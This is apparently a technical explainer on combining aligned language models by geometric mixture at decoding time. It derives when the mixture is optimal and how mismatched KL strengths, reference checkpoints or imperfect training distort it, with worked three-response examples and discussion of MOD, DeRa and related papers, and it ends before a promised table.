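# Mixing aligned language models whose starting points, KL strengths or training do not match

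## How a geometric mixture works and what it assumes

Multi-objective decoding combines several language models as they generate text, so that a user can balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity without training a new model. A developer first trains one model, called a component model, for each aim. The user then gives each aim a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The software raises each model's output probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together across models, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is called a geometric mixture.

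People mix models because the alternative, training a single model on the weighted sum of the rewards, requires a new training run for every new set of weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that a given application has few objectives (fewer than five in the cases they cite), but users might want to weight them in any number of ways.

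Multiplying the probabilities also has a mathematical justification. The geometric mixture is exactly the optimum of retraining on the weighted reward if three conditions hold: the component models all start from the same checkpoint (a saved set of model parameters), training holds them to that checkpoint with the same strength, and each reaches the exact optimum of its own objective. Models mixed in practice may not meet the first two conditions, and the usual training methods only approximate the third.

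### Reward, KL divergence and the training objective

For a fixed prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. The probability of a response is the probability of its first token (a word or piece of a word), times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as π, so π(y) is the probability of response y.

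A reward R(y) is a number that scores the response y. Writing a good scoring rule by hand is hard, so developers usually show people pairs of responses, ask which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. A policy that only maximized this reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. That is risky because a learned reward is accurate only for text similar to the text it was fitted on, and a response may score highest because of an error in the reward model.

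Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference checkpoint, π_ref, which is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The full training objective is

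J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β is the KL strength. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a large β keeps the model so close to its reference checkpoint that training hardly changes it, while a small β lets the model drift so far that it overfits the reward, loses coherence and strays off topic. Researchers call this reward hacking. The paper cites a summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in which human raters liked the summaries better as the model began to move away from its starting point, but liked them less as it moved further.

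### The exact optimum

The objective has a solution that one can write down. Putting everything under a single average gives

J(π) = −β·E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this in, the objective becomes

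J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is largest when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). The optimal policy shifts the reference checkpoint's probabilities toward high-reward responses. If response y scores one unit more than response y′, π* multiplies the checkpoint's odds of y over y′ by exp(1/β), so halving β squares the factor.

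Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Developers have to approximate π* by training.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two standard methods. The developer fits a reward model, lets the language model generate responses, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters in limited steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual score as the learned reward minus β·(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)), which builds the KL penalty into the reward. This approach avoids computing Z, but the result depends heavily on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, puts this dependence first among the method's weaknesses.

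Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for π* to give the reward, R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the unknown β·log Z cancels. The developer can then minimize a loss function directly on a fixed collection of preference pairs, raising the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and no text generation during training. But as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it works only with preference data, while methods like PPO accept any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct.

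Neither method produces π* exactly. The derivation above maximizes over all probability distributions, but a real training run searches only the distributions that one neural network can represent, with finite data and a finite number of steps. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that the closed form holds if the model is flexible enough to count as an arbitrary function. For objective i, π_i* therefore denotes the ideal policy, and π_i denotes the component model that a developer actually has.

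### Why the product is optimal

Suppose there are several rewards R_1, R_2 and so on, with user weights w_1, w_2 and so on. The user wants the best policy for the weighted reward R_w = Σ w_i R_i, under the same KL penalty as before. By the closed form, this ideal policy is

p*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R_w(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". The claim is that multiplying the components gives the same thing. To see where each assumption enters, let component i have its own reference checkpoint ref_i and its own KL strength β_i.

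If each component π_i is the exact optimum of its own objective, the product of the π_i(y)^(w_i) equals the product of the terms [ref_i(y)·exp(R_i(y)/β_i)/Z_i]^(w_i). The constants Z_i do not depend on the response y, so they cancel when the mixture is normalized. The rest of the derivation depends on this substitution, which is not valid if training does not reach the exact optimum.

If all the models share a reference checkpoint, so that every ref_i is the same π_ref, its powers multiply to π_ref(y)^(w_1 + w_2 + …), which equals π_ref(y) because the weights sum to 1. If the checkpoints differ, the formula instead contains a blend of them, ref_1(y)^(w_1) · ref_2(y)^(w_2) · ….

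**Shared KL strength.** If every β_i is the same β, the exponentials combine into exp(Σ w_i R_i(y)/β), which is exp(R_w(y)/β). If the strengths differ, each reward is divided by its own β_i, so the balance between rewards is no longer the one the user chose.

When all three conditions hold, the result is p*. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) include all three when they state this result in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. The formula is older than MOD, the decoding method of Shi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had already extended their own mixing formula to several rewards in an appendix.

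### An example with three responses

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference checkpoint gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. One objective strongly favors A, the other strongly favors B, and both rate C nearly as highly as their favorite:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(R_1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| exp(R_2) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Component 1 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
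| Component 2 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Equal mixture | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |

Because the reference is uniform and β is 1, each component is its row of exponentiated rewards divided by 8. The equal mixture is proportional to the square root of the product of the two exponentiated rewards, which is √(4·1) = 2 for A, √(1·4) = 2 for B, and √(3·3) = 3 for C. Neither component ranks C first, but the mixture does, which is correct because C has the highest average reward.

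Under the objective J for the equally weighted reward, the geometric mixture scores log(7/3), about 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the untouched reference checkpoint. Either component on its own scores about 0.72, so a user who cares equally about both objectives is better served by the reference than by a model specialized in one of them. Always answering C scores exactly 0, because the KL penalty for never answering A or B cancels the whole reward. Averaging the two components' probabilities, instead of multiplying them, also makes C the most likely answer, but with a probability of 6/16 instead of 3/7, and it scores slightly below the geometric mixture.

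The example works only because each component's probabilities carry information about responses other than its most likely one. Component 1 gives A the highest probability, but the probability it gives C still reflects how good C is for the first objective. The KL penalty preserves this information. Shi and colleagues show how it is lost in a case with no penalty. Their case has two extreme responses, each the best for one objective, and two middling ones, one of which is the better compromise. Each component puts all its probability on the best response for its own objective, and would do the same if the two middling responses swapped rewards. Since the components are identical before and after the swap, no rule for combining them can find the right compromise in both cases.

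They prove a more general version of this. Some other penalties, including total variation and chi-squared divergence, lose the same information, and for these no combination rule that uses only the components, the reference checkpoint and the weights can be reliable. Others keep the information but lead to a different formula. Multiplying powers of probabilities is correct for the particular KL penalty in J, which standard PPO and DPO also use.

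### The rule that decoders actually use

Shi and colleagues turned the mixture into a decoder called MOD. At each step, MOD runs every component on the prompt and the text so far. For each possible next token, it raises each component's probability to the power of that component's user-set weight and multiplies the results. It then emits the token with the largest product. This is equivalent to taking the weighted average of the components' logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities, and choosing the token with the highest average.

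This version of MOD is greedy, meaning it always takes the top token. It therefore does not define a distribution to sample from, and Shi and colleagues say they could not directly measure how far its output strays from the reference checkpoint. MOD can easily be changed to sample each token from the rescaled product.

MOD requires only that the models share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Averaging the models' parameters, the main low-compute alternative, also requires the same architecture and starting parameters. A user can therefore run MOD on models with quite different training histories and get output as usual, without any warning that the optimality argument no longer applies.

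Multiplying next-token probabilities only approximates the mixture over whole responses, because the product at one token does not account for how much the components differ on later tokens. In a small example by Kurennoy and colleagues, two equally weighted components assign the same probabilities to the first token. Token-by-token decoding chooses one of the two openings with probability 5/8, while the true mixture gives it 1/2. This error occurs even when every component is perfect, and resampling complete responses can reduce it.

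### Errors act like an added reward

What happens to the mixture over whole responses when the components are not ideal? Define the log error of component i as

b_i(y) = log(π_i(y)/π_i*(y))

so that π_i(y) = π_i*(y)·exp(b_i(y)). The ideal policy π_i* here is the one for the intended setting: reward R_i, the common reference checkpoint, the common β, and perfect training. Raising each component to the power w_i and multiplying, the ideal parts combine into p* as before, and the errors collect in a factor of their own. The mixed policy p, meaning the geometric mixture of the models actually supplied, is therefore

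p(y) ∝ p*(y)·exp(Σ w_i b_i(y))

Kurennoy and colleagues give this identity in an appendix. It holds exactly, for errors of any size, as long as every component gives some probability to every response that the reference checkpoint can produce. Adding the same constant to b_i for every response changes nothing, because rescaling removes it, so only differences in error between responses matter.

Now substitute the formula for p*:

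p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((R_w(y) + β·Σ w_i b_i(y))/β)

This has the same closed form with a different reward, so the mixed policy is always the exact optimum of some objective. But that objective adds a term nobody chose, β·Σ w_i b_i(y), to the reward the user asked for.

The three-response example makes this concrete. Suppose that component 1 undervalues C by a factor of three, so that its probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 instead of 4 : 1 : 3. Up to a constant, its log error is zero on A and B and −log 3 on C. What this does to the equal mixture depends on the other component:

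| Component 1 (A : B : C) | Component 2 (A : B : C) | Weighted log error on C | Mixed policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 : 3 | 1 : 4 : 3 | 0 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 : 3 | −½·log 3 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 : 9 | 0 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 : 1 | −log 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |

One component that undervalues C is enough to push it from first place to last. If the other component overvalues C by the same factor, the errors cancel and the mixture is correct, even though both components are wrong. If both undervalue C, the mixture gives it less than half its proper probability. The outcome depends on the weighted sum of the errors, so we need to know whether the components err on the same responses and in the same direction, as well as how badly each was trained.

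A user cannot detect this problem by inspecting the components' probabilities. A model with probabilities 4 : 1 : 1 would be the ideal policy for someone who thought C no better than B. More generally, any component that gives positive probability to every response under consideration is the exact optimum for the reward β·log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)), which DPO treats as the model's implicit reward. To tell whether the developer intended that reward, the user would need to know how the model was trained.

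Kurennoy and colleagues point out that the geometric mixture, which statisticians call the logarithmic opinion pool, minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences to the components, Σ w_i KL(μ‖π_i), over all distributions μ. In this sense it is the best compromise between the supplied models, however they were trained. But agreement among the models is useful only to the extent that they reflect the rewards, and the mixture keeps any mistakes they share.

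The identity covers all three broken assumptions, but each produces a different kind of log error. For a component with the wrong KL strength, the error is a multiple of its own reward. For one trained from a different checkpoint, it is the log-ratio between the two checkpoints. A user who knows the training details can write down both of these errors. There is no such formula for the error left when PPO or DPO stops short of the optimum.

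## When the models were trained with different KL strengths

Developers usually choose a KL strength by training a model several times with different values of β and keeping the best result. A value that suits one reward may be too loose or too tight for another, so component models for different objectives can end up with different strengths. Suppose this is the only mismatch, so that the components share a reference checkpoint and each is the exact optimum of its own objective at its own strength β_i. Their geometric mixture is still the exact optimum of a KL-regularized objective, but the weights in that objective differ from the ones the user chose, and nobody chose its KL strength.

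### Effective weights and effective strength

Because the components share a reference checkpoint, their product simplifies as before, except that each reward is divided by its own β_i:

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(Σ w_i R_i(y)/β_i)

Each reward now has the coefficient w_i/β_i. Let S be the sum of these coefficients, and let v_i = (w_i/β_i)/S be each one's share of the total. Then

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(S·Σ v_i R_i(y))

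This is the ideal policy for a user who chose the weights v_i and trained with a KL strength of 1/S. The v_i are the effective weights, and 1/S is the effective strength.

A small β_i makes w_i/β_i large, so the most loosely regularized model has more influence on the mixture than the user asked for. That model moved furthest from the reference checkpoint during training, so its probabilities differ more from one response to another, and these differences dominate the product.

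If two components have β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 and equal weights, their coefficients are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, so their effective weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The effective strength is 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, well below the average strength of 0.3. With positive weights, the effective strength is a weighted harmonic mean of the strengths, which is never larger than their ordinary weighted mean.

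Other user weights on the same two models give the following results:

| User weight on the β = 0.1 model | Effective weight | Effective strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 5/8 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.17 |
| 3/4 | 15/16 | 0.125 |

To balance the two objectives equally, the user has to give the loosely regularized model a weight of only 1/6. Some choice of weights gives any balance the user wants, so a user who tries many and keeps the best may never notice the mismatch. But the weights also change the effective KL strength. Raising the first weight from 1/4 to 3/4 shifts the output toward the first objective, but it also halves the effective KL strength, which moves the output further from the reference checkpoint.

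In the three-response example, suppose the developer trains component 1 with β_1 = 1/2, while component 2 keeps β_2 = 1. Halving β squares the exponentiated rewards, so component 1 changes from (4, 1, 3)/8 to (16, 1, 9)/26. The equal mixture is now proportional to √(16·1) = 4 for A, √(1·4) = 2 for B and √(9·3) ≈ 5.2 for C, which gives probabilities of about (0.36, 0.18, 0.46). C is still the most likely response, but A is twice as likely as B, although the user gave both objectives the same weight. The effective weights on the two objectives are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective KL strength is 2/3.

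For a user who wanted equal weights at β = 1, this mixture scores 0.81 on the intended objective. The ideal policy scores 0.85 and the untouched reference checkpoint 0.83, so here the mismatch lowers the score by more than ideal mixing would raise it.

The log error gives the same result. Measured against the ideal component at β = 1, the log error of component 1 is R_1·(1/β_1 − 1/β) plus a constant, and here the factor in parentheses equals 1. Multiplying by the user's weight of ½ gives an unintended reward of ½R_1 on top of the ½R_1 the user chose. The first objective's coefficient therefore rises from ½ to 1, and its effective weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

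Negative weights can make the distortion worse. Shi and colleagues allow them, as long as all the weights sum to 1, so that a user can steer away from an objective. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 are meant to put three times as much emphasis on raising R_1 as on lowering R_2. But if β_1 = 0.5 and β_2 = 0.1, the coefficients are 3 and −5, which puts more emphasis on lowering R_2 than on raising R_1.

### Restoring the user's weights

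A user who knows the β_i can undo the distortion by changing the exponents. If component i has exponent a_i, reward i has coefficient a_i/β_i, so a_i must be proportional to w_iβ_i to give the ratio the user wants. This condition does not determine the overall size of the exponents.

The simplest choice is to make them sum to 1:

a_i = w_iβ_i / Σ_j w_jβ_j

The powers of π_ref inside the components then multiply to π_ref, as before, and the mixture is the exact optimum for the user's weights at a KL strength of Σ w_jβ_j. The user can compute the mixture without running the reference checkpoint and needs to know only the ratios between the β_i. If one model has β = 0.1, the other has β = 0.5, and the weights are equal, the exponents are 1/6 and 5/6 and the mixture's KL strength is 0.3.

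The drawback is that the user cannot choose the strength directly. It changes with the weights and stays between 0.1 and 0.5 if none of them are negative. With negative weights, Σ w_jβ_j can be zero or negative, and then the formula has no sensible meaning.

To reach a chosen strength β, the user can set

a_i = w_iβ_i/β

and put the remaining exponent, 1 − Σ a_i, on the reference checkpoint. The coefficients become w_i/β, and the powers of π_ref still add up to 1, so the result is exactly the ideal policy p* for the user's weights and the chosen β. Liu and colleagues derive this form of mixture for components with a common β, where the exponents are simply the coefficients of the rewards. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use the same form to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. Substituting w_iβ_i/β for their coefficients extends it to unequal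 strengths.

The table applies both corrections to the three-response example with β_1 = 1/2 and β_2 = 1. The user wants equal weights throughout.

| Exponents (component 1, component 2, reference) | Mixed policy (A, B, C) | Effective weights | Effective strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (uncorrected) | 0.36, 0.18, 0.46 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 |
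| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.53 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

Changing the exponents to 1/3 and 2/3 makes A and B equally likely again. The result favors C slightly more than a user who wanted β = 1 would like, but it falls only 0.002 short of the best possible score, compared with 0.033 for the uncorrected mixture. In this example, nearly all of the uncorrected mixture's shortfall came from the wrong weights rather than the wrong strength. Including the reference checkpoint with an exponent of 1/4 gives (2, 2, 3)/7, exactly the mixture of the two original components.

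In the last row, the target β is 1/2, which is lower than Σ w_jβ_j = 3/4. The component exponents therefore sum to more than 1, so the exponent on the reference is negative. A negative exponent means dividing by the reference checkpoint's probabilities, which moves the output further from the checkpoint than a weighted average of the components would.

This is harmless when the components are perfect, but it also scales their training errors. Suppose both components undervalue C by a factor of three. If the exponents on the components sum to 1, the mixture does too. At β = 1 the exponents sum to 3/4, and the factor shrinks to 3^0.75, or about 2.3. At β = 1/2 they sum to 3/2, and the factor grows to 3^1.5, or about 5.2, which gives C a probability of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.53.

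It helps to look at this error as a reward. Let b_i now be the log error of component i measured against the exact optimum at its own β_i. The corrected mixture is

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((R_w(y) + Σ w_iβ_i b_i(y))/β)

The unwanted reward, Σ w_iβ_i b_i, does not depend on the β that the user picks. Lowering β makes the policy follow the whole reward more closely, including the unwanted part, much as a model trained with too small a β overfits a flawed reward model. Retraining with PPO at the lower β might correct some of the errors, because PPO scores new responses as the model changes and mixing does not.

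The correction also makes errors in tightly regularized components count for more, because it multiplies the b_i by β_i. With β = 0.1 and 0.5, the tightly regularized model gets an exponent of 5/6. That model moved only a little from the reference checkpoint, so the correction amplifies a small change, along with any noise in it.

A negative exponent also makes sampling harder. Kurennoy and colleagues correct token-by-token sampling by generating several responses and choosing among them, with each response's weight computed from the rescaling at every token. They prove that this weight never exceeds 1 when the exponents are non-negative and sum to 1. The bound does not hold when an exponent is negative, so a few rare responses can have very large weights, and a small set of samples will probably miss them.

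### Changing the KL strength of a single model

With only one component, there are no weights to restore, and the second correction becomes a way to change β after training. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. Starting from a model trained at strength β, they want the model that training at β/λ would have produced. The formula puts an exponent of λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference checkpoint:

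π_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_β(y)^λ · π_ref(y)^(1−λ)

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference checkpoint and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Values in between correspond to a stronger KL penalty. Values above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty and put a negative exponent on the reference. The identity holds only if the trained model is the exact optimum. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states this assumption explicitly when it restates the proof.

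DeRa applies the formula one token at a time by combining the two models' logits with coefficients λ and 1 − λ. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Liu and colleagues also tried combining the models' parameters, which avoids this overhead, but it performed worse. They suggest using DeRa to find a promising β and then retraining at that value.

Liu and colleagues also retrained models at several new strengths, so their experiments test how well the algebra holds when training is imperfect. The simplest experiment used the language model T5-small, with a reward of 0 for summaries whose length fell between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. They trained it with PPO at β = 0.1 and compared DeRa with retrained models over a range of λ. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. With both, the length reward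 improved as λ rose, but a larger model rated the summaries worse.

A more realistic test used Reddit posts and a reward model fitted to human preferences. Starting from a larger T5 model trained at β = 0.1, Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 10, giving strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each setting, they generated summaries of 1,000 posts, and the judge compared these with summaries from the reference checkpoint and the original trained model. DeRa and the retrained models had broadly similar win rates, even for λ above 1. The DeRa results suggested that the original β was too large, and the results from the retrained models confirmed this. When they repeated the experiment with DPO, DeRa's results again correlated with those of the retrained models, but this time favored a larger β.

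DeRa did less well on a second measure. Liu and colleagues took pairs of human-rated summaries and counted how often each model gave the preferred one a higher average log-probability per token. DeRa and the retrained models were close for small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, since λ > 1 takes the combined logits outside the range between the two models. Win rates depend only on which summary the judge prefers, so two different distributions can have the same win rate. The log-probability measure is closer to what the formula is meant to reproduce.

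The text also deteriorates at high λ. Liu and colleagues applied DeRa to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO, and asked it how to make a fake credit card. The reference checkpoint gave instructions and the trained model refused. At λ = 10 the model still refused, but its sentences were becoming incoherent. In another test, a PaLM 2 model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented content at λ = 0.011, did the task well at λ = 2, and at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word and added stray fragments. These are single examples, with no retrained model for comparison.

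Liu and colleagues also tested the safer direction with Zephyr. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, DeRa scored best near λ = 1 and almost as well at λ = 0.5. They therefore retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2, twice the original strength. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and did better on mathematics. As predicted, the larger β lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly, but these two scores do not measure how closely DeRa's own output matched the retrained model's.

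The error from decoding token by token is another reason to trust small adjustments more. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that this error, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks with the fourth power of the distance between the models as they approach agreement. Halving a small distance therefore cuts the error about sixteenfold. Their theorem covers only non-negative exponents, so it does not apply when λ > 1.

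*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea from language models to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It reports that this preserves performance while avoiding most of the computation needed to train at many values of β.

Each of these experiments uses one trained model and its reference checkpoint. They support moderate changes to β, especially increases, but they do not test the exponents w_iβ_i/β on several models trained at different KL strengths.

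### Why equal KL strengths are not enough

In the closed form, the reward and β appear only as the ratio R_i/β_i, so multiplying a reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the three-response example, suppose one developer doubles R_1 and trains at β = 1, while another keeps R_1 and trains at β = 1/2. Both get the component (16, 1, 9)/26, so nobody could tell from the model which choice was made.

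So components can share the same β and still contribute unequally. Their mixture is the exact optimum for Σ w_i R_i, but equal weights in that sum mean equal weight per unit of reward. If helpfulness scores typically differ by 5 between responses and brevity scores by 0.5, an equal mixture will mostly optimize for helpfulness.

A hand-written reward, like the length reward above, can use any units. Reward models fitted to human comparisons share a unit, because a difference in reward is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. But their scores spread out more when annotators agree more consistently, and people may easily agree on something a user hardly cares about.

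Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) address both strength and scale in *MPO*, which mixes models with the same geometric formula. They note that components trained with reinforcement learning or DPO are mathematically equivalent "provided the reference model and hyperparameter β are the same." Their main experiments meet this condition. They trained one set of models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor with β = 0.1 and another with β = 0.5, and never mixed models across the two sets.

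They also normalize each reward, replacing it with

R(y) − β·log E_π_ref[exp(R(y)/β)]

and describe this as putting the rewards on a "shared scale". But the term they subtract is the same for every response to a given prompt. It shifts all the rewards up or down together and leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a reward that varies ten times as much as another still does so afterward. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that subtracting such a term does not change the optimal policy. The shift matters for their main objective, which maximizes the lowest of several scores, because it can change which score is lowest. With fixed user weights it has no effect on the mixture at all.

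One common way to put rewards on the same scale, which Wang and colleagues mention in earlier work, is to divide each reward by its standard deviation s_i. A user who wants weights on these standardized rewards needs exponents proportional to w_iβ_i/s_i. For an exact component, the log-ratio log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) equals R_i(y)/β_i plus a constant, so its standard deviation d_i over the same responses is s_i/β_i. The exponents are then proportional to w_i/d_i, and the user can compute them from the models without knowing β_i or having the reward. In the example with β_1 = 1/2, the log-ratios of component 1 vary twice as much as those of component 2, and this rule gives exponents of 1/3 and 2/3, the same as the first correction.

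The method equalizes how far the components moved, regardless of why they moved. If one component barely moved because the reference checkpoint's responses were all about equally good for its objective, the method will still amplify it. The method also relies on the log-ratios reflecting the reward rather than training noise. A user who has a score for the combined objective could instead fit the exponents to scores on sample responses, as Hamidieh and colleagues do when β is unknown. The fitted exponents then account for the unknown β.

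Some training methods discard the scale of the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one set of models with DPO on pairs ranked by a reward, where only the order of the two responses matters. They trained another set with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares responses to the same prompt, and their recipe also discarded the scale. As a result, a model trained on a combined reward moved about as far from the reference checkpoint as a model trained on any single reward.

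The mixture usually stays closer to the reference checkpoint than a retrained model would, because the components' log-ratios partly cancel in the average when they are only weakly correlated. Hamidieh and colleagues compensate by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a factor γ, which is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ. For two equally weighted components whose log-ratios are uncorrelated and equally large, their rule gives γ = √2. The exponents are then about 0.71 on each component and −0.41 on the reference, so matching the retrained model requires extrapolation even in this simple case.

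## When the models started from different reference checkpoints

Developers start from whichever checkpoint suits the job, so component models from different sources often have different starting checkpoints. Shi and colleagues themselves mix three TÜLU models, one with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. Because their sizes differ, the three cannot all have started from the same checkpoint.

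If different reference checkpoints are the only mismatch, the models share a KL strength β and each is the exact optimum of its own objective. Their geometric mixture is then exactly optimal for the rewards and weights the user chose, but under an objective whose KL penalty pulls the policy toward a blend of all the reference checkpoints. That blend changes whenever the user changes the weights.

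### The penalty toward a blend

Component i maximizes its own objective, J_i(π) = E_π[R_i(y)] − β·KL(π‖ref_i). Taking the weighted average of these objectives gives

Σ w_i J_i(π) = E_π[R_w(y)] − β·Σ w_i KL(π‖ref_i)

The user's reward R_w appears as intended, along with a separate penalty for each reference. These penalties combine into one. Each contains log π(y), and the weights sum to 1, so

Σ w_i KL(π‖ref_i) = E_π[log π(y) − Σ w_i log ref_i(y)]

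The sum on the right is the logarithm of the product ref_1(y)^(w_1) · ref_2(y)^(w_2) · …. Let F be the total of this product over all responses, and let m(y) be the product divided by F, so that m is a probability distribution. Then

Σ w_i KL(π‖ref_i) = KL(π‖m) − log F

F does not depend on π, so the separate penalties have the same effect as a single KL penalty toward m, the normalized geometric mean of the references. By the closed form, the optimum is proportional to m(y)·exp(R_w(y)/β), which is exactly the geometric mixture of the components. With positive weights, −log F is zero if the references are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy can be close to all of them when they disagree.

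*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves the matching result for training a single model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer chooses positive weights α_i that sum to 1 and penalizes the model by Σ α_i KL(π‖ref_i). The optimum is the geometric mean of the references, with exponents α_i, multiplied by exp(R/β) and normalized. The paper presents this as the first exact solution to the problem. It uses one reward R for all the references, but the result covers the mixture if R is the weighted reward R_w and each α_i equals w_i.

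The formula requires only that the set of responses is finite and that the policy avoids any response that one of the references cannot produce, because the geometric mean gives such a response zero probability. Aminian and colleagues need stronger assumptions to bound the loss on the regularized objective when the developer estimates the reward from n preference pairs. They assume that the reward is bounded, that the set of candidate reward functions is finite, and that there is a limit on how far policies near the anchor can exceed its probabilities. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This bound covers errors in the learned reward but assumes that training finds the exact optimum for that reward.

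They also solve the problem with the divergence reversed, as KL(ref_i‖π). The anchor is then the ordinary average of the references, which keeps every response that at least one of them can produce. Standard PPO and DPO use KL(π‖ref_i), so mixtures of models trained with them get the stricter anchor, in which a response can become very unlikely if just one reference gives it a very low probability.

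Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, had already proposed training with several references, but they considered an exact solution too difficult. Their method, MRPO, uses the DPO loss with a different anchor, the weighted harmonic mean of the references:

(Σ α_i/ref_i(y))^(−1)

MRPO replaces the average of the logarithms, Σ α_i log(1/ref_i), with the logarithm of the average, log(Σ α_i/ref_i), which is never smaller. Its penalty is therefore at least as large as the true one, so MRPO maximizes a lower bound on the intended objective.

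MRPO's harmonic-mean anchor can differ greatly from the anchor of a geometric mixture. If one reference gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001, their equally weighted geometric mean is about 0.022 before normalization, while the harmonic mean is about 0.002. For long responses, the references' probabilities can differ by many powers of ten, and the harmonic mean is then practically the smallest probability divided by that reference's weight. A very low probability from one reference therefore lowers MRPO's anchor even more than it lowers the geometric mixture's.

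### What each checkpoint brings with it

A user may have a particular reference π_0 in mind, perhaps the checkpoint whose general abilities they trust most. Measured against π_0, a different starting point has the same effect as a different reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows how to write a KL penalty as part of the reward, and the same step gives

E_π[R_i] − β·KL(π‖ref_i) = E_π[R_i + β·log(ref_i/π_0)] − β·KL(π‖π_0)

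So component i behaves as if its developer had started from π_0 and trained on R_i plus a bonus of β·log(ref_i(y)/π_0(y)). The bonus is positive for text that ref_i is more likely to produce than π_0 is. If ref_i is a coding model, responses containing code get a bonus. If ref_i tends to refuse medical questions, those refusals get a bonus even if R_i has nothing to do with medicine.

Small differences in style can add up to a large bonus over a long response. If ref_i assigns the tokens of a 300-token answer log-probabilities that average 0.1 higher than π_0's, the total difference is 30. At β = 0.1, that is equivalent to 3 units of reward.

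In the three-response example, suppose component 1 still starts from the uniform checkpoint, but component 2 starts from ref_2 = (4, 4, 1)/9, which seldom produces C. Both use β = 1. Multiplying ref_2 by the exponentiated rewards (1, 4, 3) and normalizing gives (4, 16, 3)/23 for component 2. C is now the least likely response under component 2, even though its reward under the second objective is almost as high as B's. The equal mixture is proportional to √(4·4) = 4 for A, √(1·16) = 4 for B and √(3·3) = 3 for C, so it is (4, 4, 3)/11. C is no longer the most likely response, although it has the highest average reward.

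For a user who wanted the uniform reference, this mixture scores 0.80 on the intended objective, worse than the unmodified uniform checkpoint's 0.83.

In the next table, the user weight on objective 2 varies. The last column gives the ideal policy for a user who wants the uniform reference throughout.

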